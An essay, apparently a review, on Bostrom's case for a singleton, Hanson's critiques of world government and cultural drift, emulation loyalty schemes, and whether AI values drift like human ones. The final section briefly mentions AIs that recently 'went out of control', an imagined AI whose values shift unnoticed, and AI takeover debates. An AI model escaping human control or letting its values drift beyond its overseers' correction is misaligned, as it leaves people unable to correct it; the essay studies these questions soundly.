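The weakest step in this argument is the one from being poorer to losing everything. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would. A small eudaemonic country with comparable defences might survive beside a much richer neighbour as long as the technology favoured defenders. It would still lose the race for unclaimed resources, so Bostrom's argument is more convincing about distant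 stars than about a country's existing territory.

Bostrom concluded that a singleton is necessary only if the bad scenarios would happen by default, and he said that nobody knows whether they would. Even if they would, he thought the choice of policies to promote today was a separate question, because creating a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing others.

### How a singleton could keep its own values

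A singleton could lose the values it was supposed to protect. Its officials may change their minds, its citizens may redesign themselves, and its colonies may be too far away to supervise.

For changes within a single mind, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts". Before someone alters herself, she gives people she trusts the power to reverse the change if they judge that her earlier self would not have approved of its effects. An upload could instead leave a copy of herself in charge, which would watch what happened and could undo the changes within an agreed period.

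This resembles having a friend hold the car keys during a party, but it only works if the overseer can understand the altered mind, which may by then be much cleverer. Small changes could also pass one at a time even if their combined effect would have horrified the original person. An overseer could avoid this by always comparing the new mind with the first version instead of the latest one, though that would block many gradual improvements.

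Shulman (2010) described a stricter method in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. The group's managers thoroughly test an emulation's loyalties and save a copy of it. They run many copies of this saved version, deleting each one after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh one, so that no copy exists long enough to develop different values.

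Deletion could also be extremely profitable. A superorganism could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy for every short task and delete it afterwards, so nobody would work tired or bored. It could also try different ways of training thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Workers who cared about their own survival would refuse to be deleted, and Shulman expected superorganisms to outbid them for computing power in an unregulated market.

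Enough people might volunteer to start such a group. In a 2009 survey cited by Shulman, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with a similar view of copies might think deletion little worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for her country might also accept deletion if other copies could take up her projects.

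But periodic replacement conflicts with learning. A judge whose copies last a week cannot gain ten years of experience unless someone saves a new version after the training, and the training may have changed her values. Testing the new version would help only if the testers knew what to look for.

Superorganisms might themselves be an example of what Bostrom feared. Their members could be conscious and devoted to a cause, yet spend their whole existence on one task. Shulman worried that competition could fill the world with inhuman values before anyone formed a singleton. He therefore recommended choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, because later ones would probably inherit their character.

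Space colonies present the problem on a larger scale. Bostrom suggested giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including one requiring them to give their offspring the same desire. The checks on each new generation would improve with technology until the probability of defection approached zero. He thought a singleton could also postpone large-scale colonisation until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal.

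Each probe's chance of defecting would have to fall faster than the number of probes rose. If the number of probes doubled in each generation while each probe's chance of defecting halved, the expected number of defectors would be the same in every generation. With enough generations, one would almost certainly appear. It could then spread freely unless loyal colonies nearby could stop it.

If these methods worked well enough, they would produce lock-in. *What is lock-in?* includes a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in when a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds them and they do not change over time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, so institutions built on it could pursue almost any values for at least millions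 of years, and plausibly trillions.

That is a claim about what would be feasible, and it applies to cruel values as much as to kind ones. Shulman noted that a government could station one loyal copy beside every resident. It could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny. Preventing drift more successfully therefore makes the initial choice of values more important.

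### Hanson's case against control at world scale

Bostrom recognised this danger in 2005, when he wrote that a singleton puts all of civilisation's eggs in one basket. If a single country adopts a ruinous economic policy today, its neighbours may overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might preserve different societies within it to reduce the danger.

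Hanson centres his case on such dangers. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he accepts that global government could suppress war, support trade and deal with problems such as climate change. But it would have to hold together very different populations, and its leaders would be freer to fight each other for advantage and to suppress dissent. He adds another danger, which he calls rot.

Hanson observes that large computer programs become harder to change as programmers add interdependent features, until somebody discards the program and starts again. Bodies of law become similarly tangled. Older companies tend to grow more slowly, industries dominated by very few companies innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Yet biospheres, and industries with many competitors, keep producing new things. Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to and leaves the question open.

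The comparison is suggestive but inconclusive. Some of the evidence is mixed, since Hanson reports that a company's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age. A world government that enforced a few simple rules and left the rest to competition might also resemble a biosphere more than a company. Hanson asks whether keeping such a system simple and modular would be enough.

Decay would make a singleton worse at keeping anyone's values, but it also makes permanent tyranny less of a concern, because a decaying government will eventually lose power and competition will then resume. Critics therefore can't treat inevitable decay and permanent tyranny as equally likely. A government might still do lasting harm before it fell, for example by preventing the settlement of space.

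In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson considers a faster kind of failure, in which a world government destroys civilisation. He compares it to a person who would kill herself in any month she felt suicidal. To live 83 years, she would have to go about a thousand months in a row without feeling that way. A world government able to destroy civilisation would likewise have to avoid deciding to do so, or making any other fatal misjudgement, for as long as it existed. If one power in a divided world destroys itself, others can take over its territory.

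This is right only if the damage stays local. Suppose each of ten independent powers has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself in a given century. If each can destroy only itself, the chance that all ten are destroyed in the same century is one in 10²⁰. But if each has weapons that would kill everyone, the chance that at least one of them uses them is almost 10 percent. A single world government with the same 1 percent risk would then be safer. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point about American and Russian nuclear weapons. Another replied that governments do not change moods at random, because a new majority usually has to last for years before it can act.

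Hanson objects to control most clearly in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, an October 2021 post. The "long reflection" is a proposal associated with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then put off irreversible projects such as settling space while it worked out what is truly valuable. Suggested lengths for this delay ranged from centuries to millions of years.

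Hanson replied that irreversible change comes from many small choices about work, family and technology as well as from a few dramatic decisions. These choices influence one another, and within a few decades their combined results are too hard to undo. A government that prevented this for centuries would have to intrude on people's lives far more than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also grow used to an unchanging world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

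Ord had a much lighter arrangement in mind. He guessed that the safest course would be the fewest binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. Such rules might prevent a premature race into space without freezing daily life, but they would not affect the ordinary drift of values. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against anyone who wants the reflection to preserve values while people examine them.

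*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a society without competition might reach poor conclusions. Harsh conditions and war have punished groups that misunderstood the world, and a sheltered society would lose that correction. The argument works better for beliefs about facts than for values, because an army that misjudges the range of its guns will lose battles, but winning doesn't show that an army's aims were good.

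Hanson's worry has since changed. He long thought that any world government would probably soon collapse, because existing governments are too incompetent to run a whole world. But he invented futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, organisations could grow much larger. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had overlooked the most worrying possibility, a capable world government with bad goals. It might keep its residents comfortable and stop rivals from emerging while the population shrank towards extinction.

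In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson writes that he can't think of a more promising solution to cultural drift (his name for cultures losing adaptive norms) than better governance. He also suggests that weak governments may have been a major reason for the competition that kept past cultures adaptive. Competent governance could therefore make some societies much more adaptive and others much less so. He expects this variety to help in the long run because the better-adapted societies would spread, but that requires more than one society.

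Hanson thus objects to putting everyone under the same government, because nobody could then replace it if it chose badly, but he does not oppose strong government as such. In September 2026 he applied this distrust to AI. He accepted much of the fear that future AIs' values will drift, but opposed regulation because he thinks the world's governance mechanisms are not good enough to make it a good bet.

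Bostrom could answer that Hanson judges future institutions by present ones. In 2005 Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. This is a fair point about what is possible, but Hanson's argument in his later posts no longer depends on a world government being incompetent. If a world government were excellent at pursuing its goals, it would matter even more who chose them.

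### Law and property instead of shared values

Hanson's alternative is to worry less about what descendants or machines want and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to retire to another country. They would look for low prices, congenial neighbours and protection from crime. They would hardly choose a country by how its people answer surveys about values, or prefer one whose people were short, stupid and sickly.

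Hanson thinks the same applies to robots far more capable than people. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, then humans can live on their "retirement income" in whatever strange world the robots build. People who get what they want by trading need not care much what the other side wants. Different tastes can even help. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he notes that someone who loves sea views should prefer rich neighbours who love mountains, since they won't bid up the price of coastal property.

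In the same post he addresses the fear that richer rivals will threaten one's descendants' survival. Interest rates have long been high, so modest savings and secure property could support many descendants. A thousand dollars invested at 3 percent a year would grow to about seven million in 300 years if none of it were lost to theft, taxes or revolution. Few fortunes have survived that long, so the plan depends almost entirely on keeping the property secure.

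But savings would preserve descendants, not necessarily their values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was a proof that AI systems, and any systems they create, will always have benign values. Hanson thought contracts would need far less control than such proofs and had many successful precedents. However, people paid to behave loyally may do so without caring about the purpose of that behaviour.

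One reader of the earlier post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Hanson would presumably answer that they could use only materials they owned. That requires an enforcer the robots cannot ignore, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* examines where one might come from. At present, a large law-abiding majority can defeat any strong person who attacks a weak one. This arrangement might survive among machines as long as machines holding most of the power remained committed to it. People are probably safe if that commitment comes from something any agents in such a situation would share, but they may not be if it depends on human traits such as empathy or conformity.

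Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose creating this commitment through private law. They argue that humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma under today's law. Each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other side chooses, though both would be better off at peace. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as companies already can. An AI with income and property would have something to lose in a war. Whether that was enough to keep the peace would depend on how much more the AI could gain by winning.

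Secure property could also create a kind of lock-in. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers an initial division of star systems among different owners. The owners might later trade or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Forethought puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three, and suggests that many ways of making such arrangements permanent could then arrive in quick succession. Hanson's law might therefore preserve the values of whoever owned the stars first, even without a singleton.

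A universal law might also be closer to a singleton than Hanson's opposition to one suggests. Bostrom's definition includes a stable alliance of powers, or a code that everyone follows and enforces. If every power obeyed one law and punished those who broke it, the world would have much of what Bostrom asked for. But Hanson's law would keep the peace and leave the rest to competition, while Bostrom also wanted the singleton to favour eudaemonic agents, for example through taxes and subsidies.

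### Agreements between separate powers

Separate powers might agree to limit particular kinds of competition without creating a common government. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who faced overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules themselves. Governments have also cooperated to restrict CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government to force them.

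Both cases had advantages that a world of uploads might lack. The fishers could see who was in the wrong place, and none of them could quickly make a thousand copies of himself. Countries could replace CFCs without giving up much economic growth. An agreement to limit copying or outsourcing would be much harder to keep, because someone who broke it might outgrow the others before they noticed.

Technology might make such agreements easier. Assadi explains that states may fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about their relative strength and can't prove their own without revealing secrets. To show that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the United States might have to reveal information that would help an enemy find them. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, and Assadi suggests that some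 future version might help. A reliable lie detector would also let leaders show how determined they were. States would still need a way to bind themselves, since no court can force a great power to keep its word.

Shulman's copies offer a possible answer to that. He imagines two hostile countries that agree to restrict a dangerous technology. Each country is run by copies from a different superorganism. They form joint inspection teams with members from both sides. Each member can warn the outside world independently, but only in short public messages that leave no room for codes. The inspectors regularly revert to saved versions of themselves, so they forget any military secrets they have seen. Each country could then let inspectors go everywhere without exposing itself to attack.

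The same loyalty could make war more likely if no treaty existed. Shulman describes two powers in a standoff where whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90 percent of its own people to retaliation. Ordinary people would be terrified of such a victory, but a superorganism might regard the losses as routine, since it deletes and replaces its members every day and could rebuild them with the hardware it captured.

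Joint inspections on a large enough scale would turn the parties into a singleton, as Shulman himself says. The boundary between an alliance and a government is already unclear. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Agreements can therefore lead gradually to a singleton, and the parties can stop along the way if the joint institutions work badly. Bostrom's argument suggests that if they stopped too early, competition would continue in areas the agreements didn't cover.

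### Bostrom's later argument for global governance

Bostrom returned to the subject in a paper on what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Hanson (2018) responded in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology a civilisation will probably destroy itself unless it has much stronger government than we have today. The danger comes from weak preventive policing, weak global governance and the wide variety of people's motives. If a weapon that could kill millions were easy to make, for example, somebody would eventually want to use it.

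This newer argument concerns a sudden catastrophe that a few people could cause, whereas in 2004 Bostrom feared slow selection among agents who might all behave peacefully. Extra policing might prevent the catastrophe but do nothing about selection, so more efficient ways of life could still displace music and friendship.

Some readers took the later paper as a plan for worldwide surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the case for it, but its author accepted in a discussion that Bostrom was offering a reason for surveillance that other considerations might outweigh. Bostrom says the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and he also discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance. He was similarly cautious in 2004, when he did not recommend creating a singleton at once. But the newer argument leaves less time to wait, because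 people might see selection at work and respond, while a single use of such a weapon could come without warning.

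## Cultural drift, Hanson's later worry about unguided value change

Hanson opposes giving any single power control over the world's values, and he has sometimes sounded ready to accept whatever values emerge without such control. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased conversations in which Hanson argued that values have always changed because successful cultures survive and others copy them. Hanson's most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that people could barely keep up with today's rate of change, Hanson replied that they would still adapt if the economy doubled every year.

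Hanson has since become much less confident. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he told a 2024 forecasting conference that he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem". He now thinks modern cultures are changing their basic values in ways that will eventually make them fail. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a post in which he says he deeply loves his own culture's festivals, songs and stories, but now sees that culture as broken and feels betrayed by it.

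### Four conditions for a healthy culture

Hanson uses "culture" to mean roughly the norms, values and marks of status that a large population shares. A culture can preserve a useful rule that nobody understands. For example, if one village shares grain better in bad years, more of its people survive, and neighbouring villages may copy the practice.

In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson names four conditions that determine how well this process works. There must be many different cultures for selection to act on. Selection must be strong, so that cultures with bad rules lose their land or people. The environment must change slowly enough for good rules to remain good while they spread. Cultures must also change slowly from within, or they will acquire new mistakes faster than selection can remove old ones.

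Hanson thinks all four conditions have worsened. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, from October 2026, he writes that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which faced frequent war, famine and disease. These merged into a hundred or so national cultures, and then into a few world cultures so rich and peaceful that they almost never die. The world economy took about a thousand years to double in the peasant era and now doubles every twenty years. Peasants distrusted change, whereas modern people give their highest status to activists who transform the culture's morals.

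How common ruinous customs become depends on how often cultures adopt them and how often selection removes the cultures that do. Suppose 5 percent of healthy cultures adopt a ruinous custom each century, and half of all cultures with such a custom then collapse and healthy neighbours replace them. In the long run, only about 5 percent of cultures will have a ruinous custom. If 20 percent adopt one each century and only 5 percent of the affected cultures collapse, the share settles at about 79 percent. If the world had only one culture and it collapsed, there would be no healthy neighbour to replace it.

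Hanson thinks business and technology still improve, because a firm can try a new product or method while other firms carry on as before. He worries instead about customs that people can change only together. He describes these as game-theoretic equilibria, in which each person does best by following the custom as long as others do. A couple who want to start a family at 20, for example, will find it hard if employers expect applicants to have spent those years studying. Basic moral values are especially hard to vary locally, because people punish those who reject them.

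Hanson uses "drift" to mean something closer to unsteered change than to random change. Some readers object to the word because many of these changes have a clear direction, but a boat that nobody steers still drifts when the current always carries it the same way.

Hanson often uses companies as an example of cultural drift. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he says firms last less than 20 years in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and fall mostly because their cultures go bad. Chief executives have the power and incentive to prevent this, yet two-thirds of their attempts to change a firm's culture fail. He thinks the average stays high only because new firms keep arriving. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that firms in the index have usually been lucky and luck does not last. Steady decay also fits poorly with Hanson's observation that old companies seem no more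 likely to die than young ones.

In *Cultural Scope*, Hanson softens his diagnosis somewhat. Some customs have become nearly worldwide, but others remain local, and people can now vary many practices that tradition fixed for peasants. The largest cultures thus control fewer parts of life, and their drift probably does less harm. He would like to reduce their scope further, but admits that nobody understands well what determines it.

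### What the dreamtime essay missed

In 2024, Hanson asked how he had come so close to the idea of cultural drift in his 2009 dreamtime essay and still missed it. He had noticed that modern cultures were less varied and under weaker selection than earlier ones. But the subject of delusions had distracted him, and he had not noticed that cultures were also changing faster from within. He was also comparing three long eras, so he gave little thought to how the effects might change during the middle one.

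He had also not considered how hard and painful it might be to strengthen selection again. In the 2009 essay, he presented the return of adaptive behaviour as the end of a brief, strange age, but his later posts suggest that it could come through the decline of his own civilisation.

Hanson considers falling fertility the clearest sign of this decline. In his account, global births peaked in 2016, and population will start to fall in about 30 years, after which innovation will almost stop. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) to take over. He says both groups double every 20 years, as Christians did for three centuries in the Roman Empire. At that rate, half a million people would become about 16 billion in 300 years.

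One reader replied that such groups can exist only if the societies around them protect them. Another pointed out that both groups existed, though they lived less well, long before their neighbours became technologically advanced. Hanson has conceded that his projection is naive and not very likely, but he thinks it more likely than any other equally specific scenario.

In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson fears that humanity will lose, at least for a while, democracy, pacifism, gender equality, sexual freedom, legal due process and open inquiry. These are recent values, and he wants to keep them. He does not expect humanity to die out.

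### Too much selection or too little

Hanson fears that selection is now too weak to keep cultures viable, and he sees competition as the cure. Bostrom has the opposite concern, that competition will make selection too strong for the things people value to survive.

Hanson lists eight ways to improve his four conditions. In one, which he calls "Malthusian AI", AIs or ems reach human level, competition drives wages down to subsistence, and the new minds are free to evolve their own cultures. In 2004, Bostrom described much the same situation as the way friendship and play might disappear. When Hanson polled people on the eight options, Malthusian AI ranked clearly worst overall. This somewhat surprised him, because people often tell him that AI will solve everything.

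Both fears could be justified, because Hanson is concerned with selection among whole cultures over the next few centuries and Bostrom with selection among minds that can copy themselves. They also use different standards. A culture of joyless workers might last a million years, which would meet Hanson's standard of viability but not Bostrom's standard of value. There may be no level of competition that is strong enough to keep cultures alive and weak enough to preserve what their members love.

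Hanson has moved some way towards Bostrom. In *the end of culture*, he prefers steering culture deliberately to reviving blind selection through a collapse of society or a division of the world into isolated cultures, which he rejects as terrible or infeasible. Bostrom wanted to protect the activities people value by changing what competition rewards, whereas Hanson wants to help people's cultures survive competition by changing what they value and how they govern themselves.

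In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, Hanson discusses four earlier writers who also wanted people to manage cultural evolution. He complains that none of them explained how to stop leaders from serving themselves while claiming to serve the culture. One of them, David Sloan Wilson, called for a world government designed to maximise the world's welfare, but Hanson objects to control on that scale.

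In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) diagnoses nearly the opposite problem to Hanson's. Tan argues that competition leads people and institutions to pursue proxies, simple indicators that stand in for their real goals. Those who pursue proxies most efficiently become more common, and popular culture, universities and cities become more alike. This brings short-term success but removes the variety that long-term adaptation needs.

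Tan identifies a tension between two of Hanson's conditions, though by argument rather than measurement. Strong selection reduces variety unless something keeps producing more. One of Hanson's readers similarly argued that if 100,000 cultures compete, most should disappear as the better ones spread. A loss of variety might then be a sign that selection has worked well, though it would still leave the survivors with fewer alternatives if conditions changed.

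### Whether the world's values are converging

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of people about politics, religion, family and morals. To test whether the world was developing a single set of values, researchers compared survey answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They calculated the average answer in each country and measured how widely the averages were spread. If values were converging, the spread should have shrunk.

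Between 1981 and 2022, the spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The largest increase, 141 percent, was on whether homosexuality can be justified. The spread grew by 61 percent for euthanasia and by 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. In each country's first survey, 39 percent of people in Australia and 32 percent in Pakistan named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18 percent did in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan.

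Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world on questions of personal freedom. Countries in the same region became more alike. Among 33 countries with data for three successive decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the researchers found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

These results count against the claim that a few world cultures have replaced national ones. They are weaker evidence against Hanson's longer history, because a survey that began in 1981 cannot show what happened to peasant cultures in the eighteenth century. National averages could also hide growing similarity among elites, the people Hanson mostly has in mind when he describes a world monoculture. Countries whose people disagree about divorce and obedience may still share the customs that matter for survival, since fertility has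 fallen in nearly all of them.

Although the survey counts against Hanson's claim about variety, it supports his claim about the speed of change. It found that Western attitudes towards homosexuality and divorce changed greatly within one lifetime, which is the kind of fast internal change he worries about.

Some readers think the trend towards a single culture has already reversed, because China has risen and people online can join communities with very different norms. Political opinion in the United States did become more polarised between 1988 and 2024, as groups with different views moved further apart from 2008 to 2020. Another reader replied that members of different online communities still live under the same laws, so they can't organise their lives very differently.

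### Caplan and the success of Western culture

Hanson has discussed cultural drift with Bryan Caplan, who introduced the recording in *Hanson-Caplan* together with his own book, *You Have No Right to Your Culture*. A commenter there wrote that Caplan took it for granted that Western culture is winning because it is simply better, and that this assumption is incompatible with Hanson's prediction that insular religious groups will replace it.

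A reader of Hanson's blog made a similar case, pointing out that millions of people risk their lives to reach rich Western countries while hardly anyone moves in the other direction. Another reader answered that Hanson calls the culture maladaptive because it won't last, however well its members live.

Western culture could eventually lose even if it is winning now, because it depends on converts from other populations, and many of those populations are having fewer children too. For Caplan to be right in the long run, Western culture must keep attracting people from groups such as the Amish, which work hard to keep their members from leaving.

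Other critics deny that selection among cultures has become weak. One pointed out that slavery went out of fashion without many people dying, because ideas can compete by moving from mind to mind. Hanson accepts that many practices still evolve well within cultures, but he worries about the most basic shared values, where activists and arguments may spread a change long before anyone can tell whether it is adaptive. Although the end of slavery shows that such values can change without mass death, it doesn't show that the changes tend to help a culture survive.

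### Restoring variety

Hanson's most direct remedy for lost variety is to divide the world into dozens of insular cultures that still trade but have much less travel and communication between them. Respondents to his polls rated this among the most desirable and achievable options, though he has since come to doubt it.

Small groups could instead found isolated communities that have many children but keep more modern values than the Amish. Hanson notes that only a tiny fraction of cults have ever lasted this way, and that few people seem interested in the isolation. The new communities would also drift in time. Settling other stars would reliably separate cultures, but in *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* he observes that the problem would remain within each star system.

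Another possibility is to slow the changes themselves. In *Five Slogans*, Hanson recommends letting people change their methods freely while being conservative about their ultimate goals. His poll respondents liked the idea of treating cultural activists as villains, but thought it would be extremely hard to achieve. It would also protect a culture's existing mistakes.

### Prediction markets with a distant goal

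Hanson's favourite remedy is futarchy, his proposal for government guided by betting markets. A large state would give perhaps 30 percent of the weight to a distant goal that a collapse of civilisation would delay, such as a million people living in space. The other 70 percent would go to peace, income, leisure and similar aims.

Suppose the markets predict that a policy would raise the score for ordinary aims by 2 points and lower the score for the distant goal by 5. The combined score would fall by 0.1, since (0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 5) = −0.1, and the state would reject the policy. If the distant goal had a weight of only 20 percent, the combined score would rise by 0.6, and the state would adopt it.

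Hanson wants people to treat the distant goal as sacred, so that they are proud to sacrifice for it and ashamed to abandon it. Few people care whether their culture is adaptive, but many might care about space or human immortality. Such a goal would give them a reason to keep their civilisation going.

He admits that this might fail. Futarchy has only reached small trials after 25 years, and even the best experts have little idea which policies would change a culture in the right way. Markets can only combine what traders already know. He therefore suggests that companies practise first, with linked markets on their share price, measures of their culture, and possible policies. Each trader could then bet on the part of the problem they understood best.

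Traders in shares get quick results, but hardly anyone who bought a bet on a goal centuries away, such as the settlement of space, would live to collect. Its price today would therefore depend on what traders thought later traders would pay. The state would also need enough people to adopt the sacred goal, and Hanson considers changing shared values the hardest part of any deliberate solution.

### Letting capitalism shape AI cultures

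Hanson believes for-profit firms still evolve well as a group because bad ones fail. He would therefore extend capitalism to areas of life that law and custom now protect from it. His proposals include for-profit governments and payments from investors to parents who raise profitable children. He acknowledges that most people hate such ideas.

People seem to mind less when firms shape AIs. Firms would make more copies of AIs whose habits earned money, so AI cultures would face strong selection. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says this has made him a little more optimistic, provided that human-level AI or ems arrive before present civilisation falls.

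Hanson thinks people could block this by loving or hating AIs too much. If they loved them, they might give them many of the protections from the market that humans have. If they feared them, they might pass laws that tied AIs to human culture and kept them from developing more adaptive ones. He hopes for an attitude in between. But in *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* he notes that AIs and ems would strengthen selection without directly addressing the other causes of drift.

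A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to do without people. The reader accused Hanson of using "adaptive" in several senses. A culture may be adaptive because it spreads, or because it helps its human members survive and have children. An AI may be adaptive because it makes a profit for its owner, who then runs more copies, or because it helps the human culture around it.

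These kinds of success can conflict. A monastic order can last for centuries by recruiting, though its monks have no children. An AI companion could make a lot of money and spread widely while the people who bought it had smaller families. The reader thought capitalism already made families smaller, because employers take time away from family life and advertisers sell things that compete with children.

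The objection is most damaging to the AI proposal, because selection for profit might keep AI cultures vigorous without preserving the democracy, gender equality or open inquiry that Hanson hopes to save. The objection is less damaging to his proposal in *Four Culture Fixes* to reward leaders according to their group's estimated influence a century or two from now. That measure would include influence through both DNA and culture, though somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

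Hanson argues that anyone with goals for their long-term lineage must behave adaptively, because otherwise the lineage will soon end. This gives parents a reason to welcome profitable AIs only if they would count those AIs among their descendants.

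## Whether value change in AI differs from value change in human descendants

Hanson counts AIs among humanity's descendants and expects their values to change for much the same reasons that human values do. In September 2026 he argued that anyone who fears such change in AIs should fear it in people too. This argument doesn't settle how much to fear value change, since someone could accept it and worry about both kinds of descendant or about neither.

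Hanson was writing in a week of intense public discussion about whether AIs might kill everyone. Many people thought this likely and wanted to slow and regulate AI development, and the alarm had grown because a few AIs had recently gone out of control. Hanson accepted much of their reasoning but thought it applied to far more than AI.

### The parity argument

Hanson begins with the fear of AI he finds most reasonable. AIs will plausibly dominate the world eventually, and people will then depend on what AIs want. He thinks a few hostile AIs would matter little because the rest could overrule them, so he looks at the middle of the range of AI values, weighting each AI by its power. He finds that middle friendly at present, and he thinks today's chatbots are more law-abiding than most people and value humans more than most people do. But AIs' values could change, and nobody can prove that they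 won't.

Hanson believes that in most minds, human or artificial, values depend on many parts that also do other work, so the values change when those parts do. For example, someone who moves from a village to a city acquires new habits, friends and ambitions, and after ten years she may care much less about her family's honour, though nobody has argued her out of it. A mind that stored its values separately could keep them while the rest of it changed.

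Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes something similar in an imaginary scenario about an AI called Agent-0, which has a long-term memory so that it can learn about new research topics for months at a time. Sometimes Agent-0 thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to something like democracy has changed and is not sure why. The scenario illustrates how ordinary learning could alter an AI's values without anyone intending it.

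While people control AIs, they can look for such changes and correct them. Hanson says people who fear AI are thinking of a later time, when AIs are too powerful, fast and opaque to manage. They want to stop AIs from gaining power until designers can keep an AI's values from changing or make AIs permanently obedient.

Hanson asks why people who worry about value change in AI don't worry in the same way about their own descendants. He reports that most of them believe kindness is deeply embedded in human DNA, which will hardly change in the next few centuries. Hanson replies that the values we admire in people around us come mostly from culture, and he cites the Aztecs, whose values were very alien to ours. He adds that culture now changes fast, and that youth movements have repeatedly transformed common values over the past century and a half. He thinks a future generation might even want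 to kill many other people.

Others told Hanson that human values change because people reason their way towards moral truth. He answers that nobody can name arguments that both changed recent moral views and would have persuaded our ancestors. He compares this faith in human reasoning to his colleagues' confidence that no silicon machine could be conscious. The comparison is unfair to anyone who thinks moral reasoning depends on feelings such as sympathy, because an AI might lack those feelings whatever it is made of.

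### Earlier versions of the dispute

Hanson has held a similar view since at least 2008, when he debated the future of AI with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in blog posts. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

In his post "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson described our heritage as the designs of cells and minds, together with the habits of hunting, farming and industry. Competition produced most of these innovations, which contain values as well as beliefs. Hanson expected people to replace older parts of this heritage with newer ones, perhaps exchanging biological brains for computers within a century. Later minds might have a new design but keep much of the old content, and values would continue to change as the heritage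 grew.

Hanson contrasted this with the view he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a small team of geniuses designs an AI that reinvents everything from scratch, so nothing from the past survives unless the team has made the AI value it. Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views. He did not want programmers to give an AI their own values, and proposed that it should work out what the whole human species would want after reflection. Hanson replied that this proposal was still Yudkowsky's own preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war.

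Yudkowsky asked Hanson why he did not seem upset about changing values, and whether he would regard any such change as an overwhelming disaster. Yudkowsky argued that if almost nobody in the future shares your values, you should expect the future to contain very little that you value. He asked what good things Hanson expected to exist even if hardly anyone cared about them for their own sake.

Hanson's example of a future change was an em who is only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of her survive. He could see why ems would feel this way and did not think it terrible. He added that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. Yudkowsky learned from this example about a change that Hanson could accept, but not about one that he would find unacceptable.

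Yudkowsky also thought that a badly designed AI might accidentally alter its own values while improving itself, until it became clever enough to improve without altering them. Its values would then stay fixed forever. If he is right, AI differs from every human generation so far, because people with bad values die and their successors may want something else. The parity argument is much stronger if many AIs compete and keep changing, as Hanson expects.

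In his 2018 post *On Value Drift*, Hanson considered AIs whose values don't change internally. Designers might store an AI's values in a small, separate part of the system and keep spare copies, which would make the AI much less open to changes of mind or culture. But selection and luck could still change the values of the AI population, as they could with exactly copied ems. Hanson told people who worried about AI that they really wanted "long term stability in a universe that more naturally changes".

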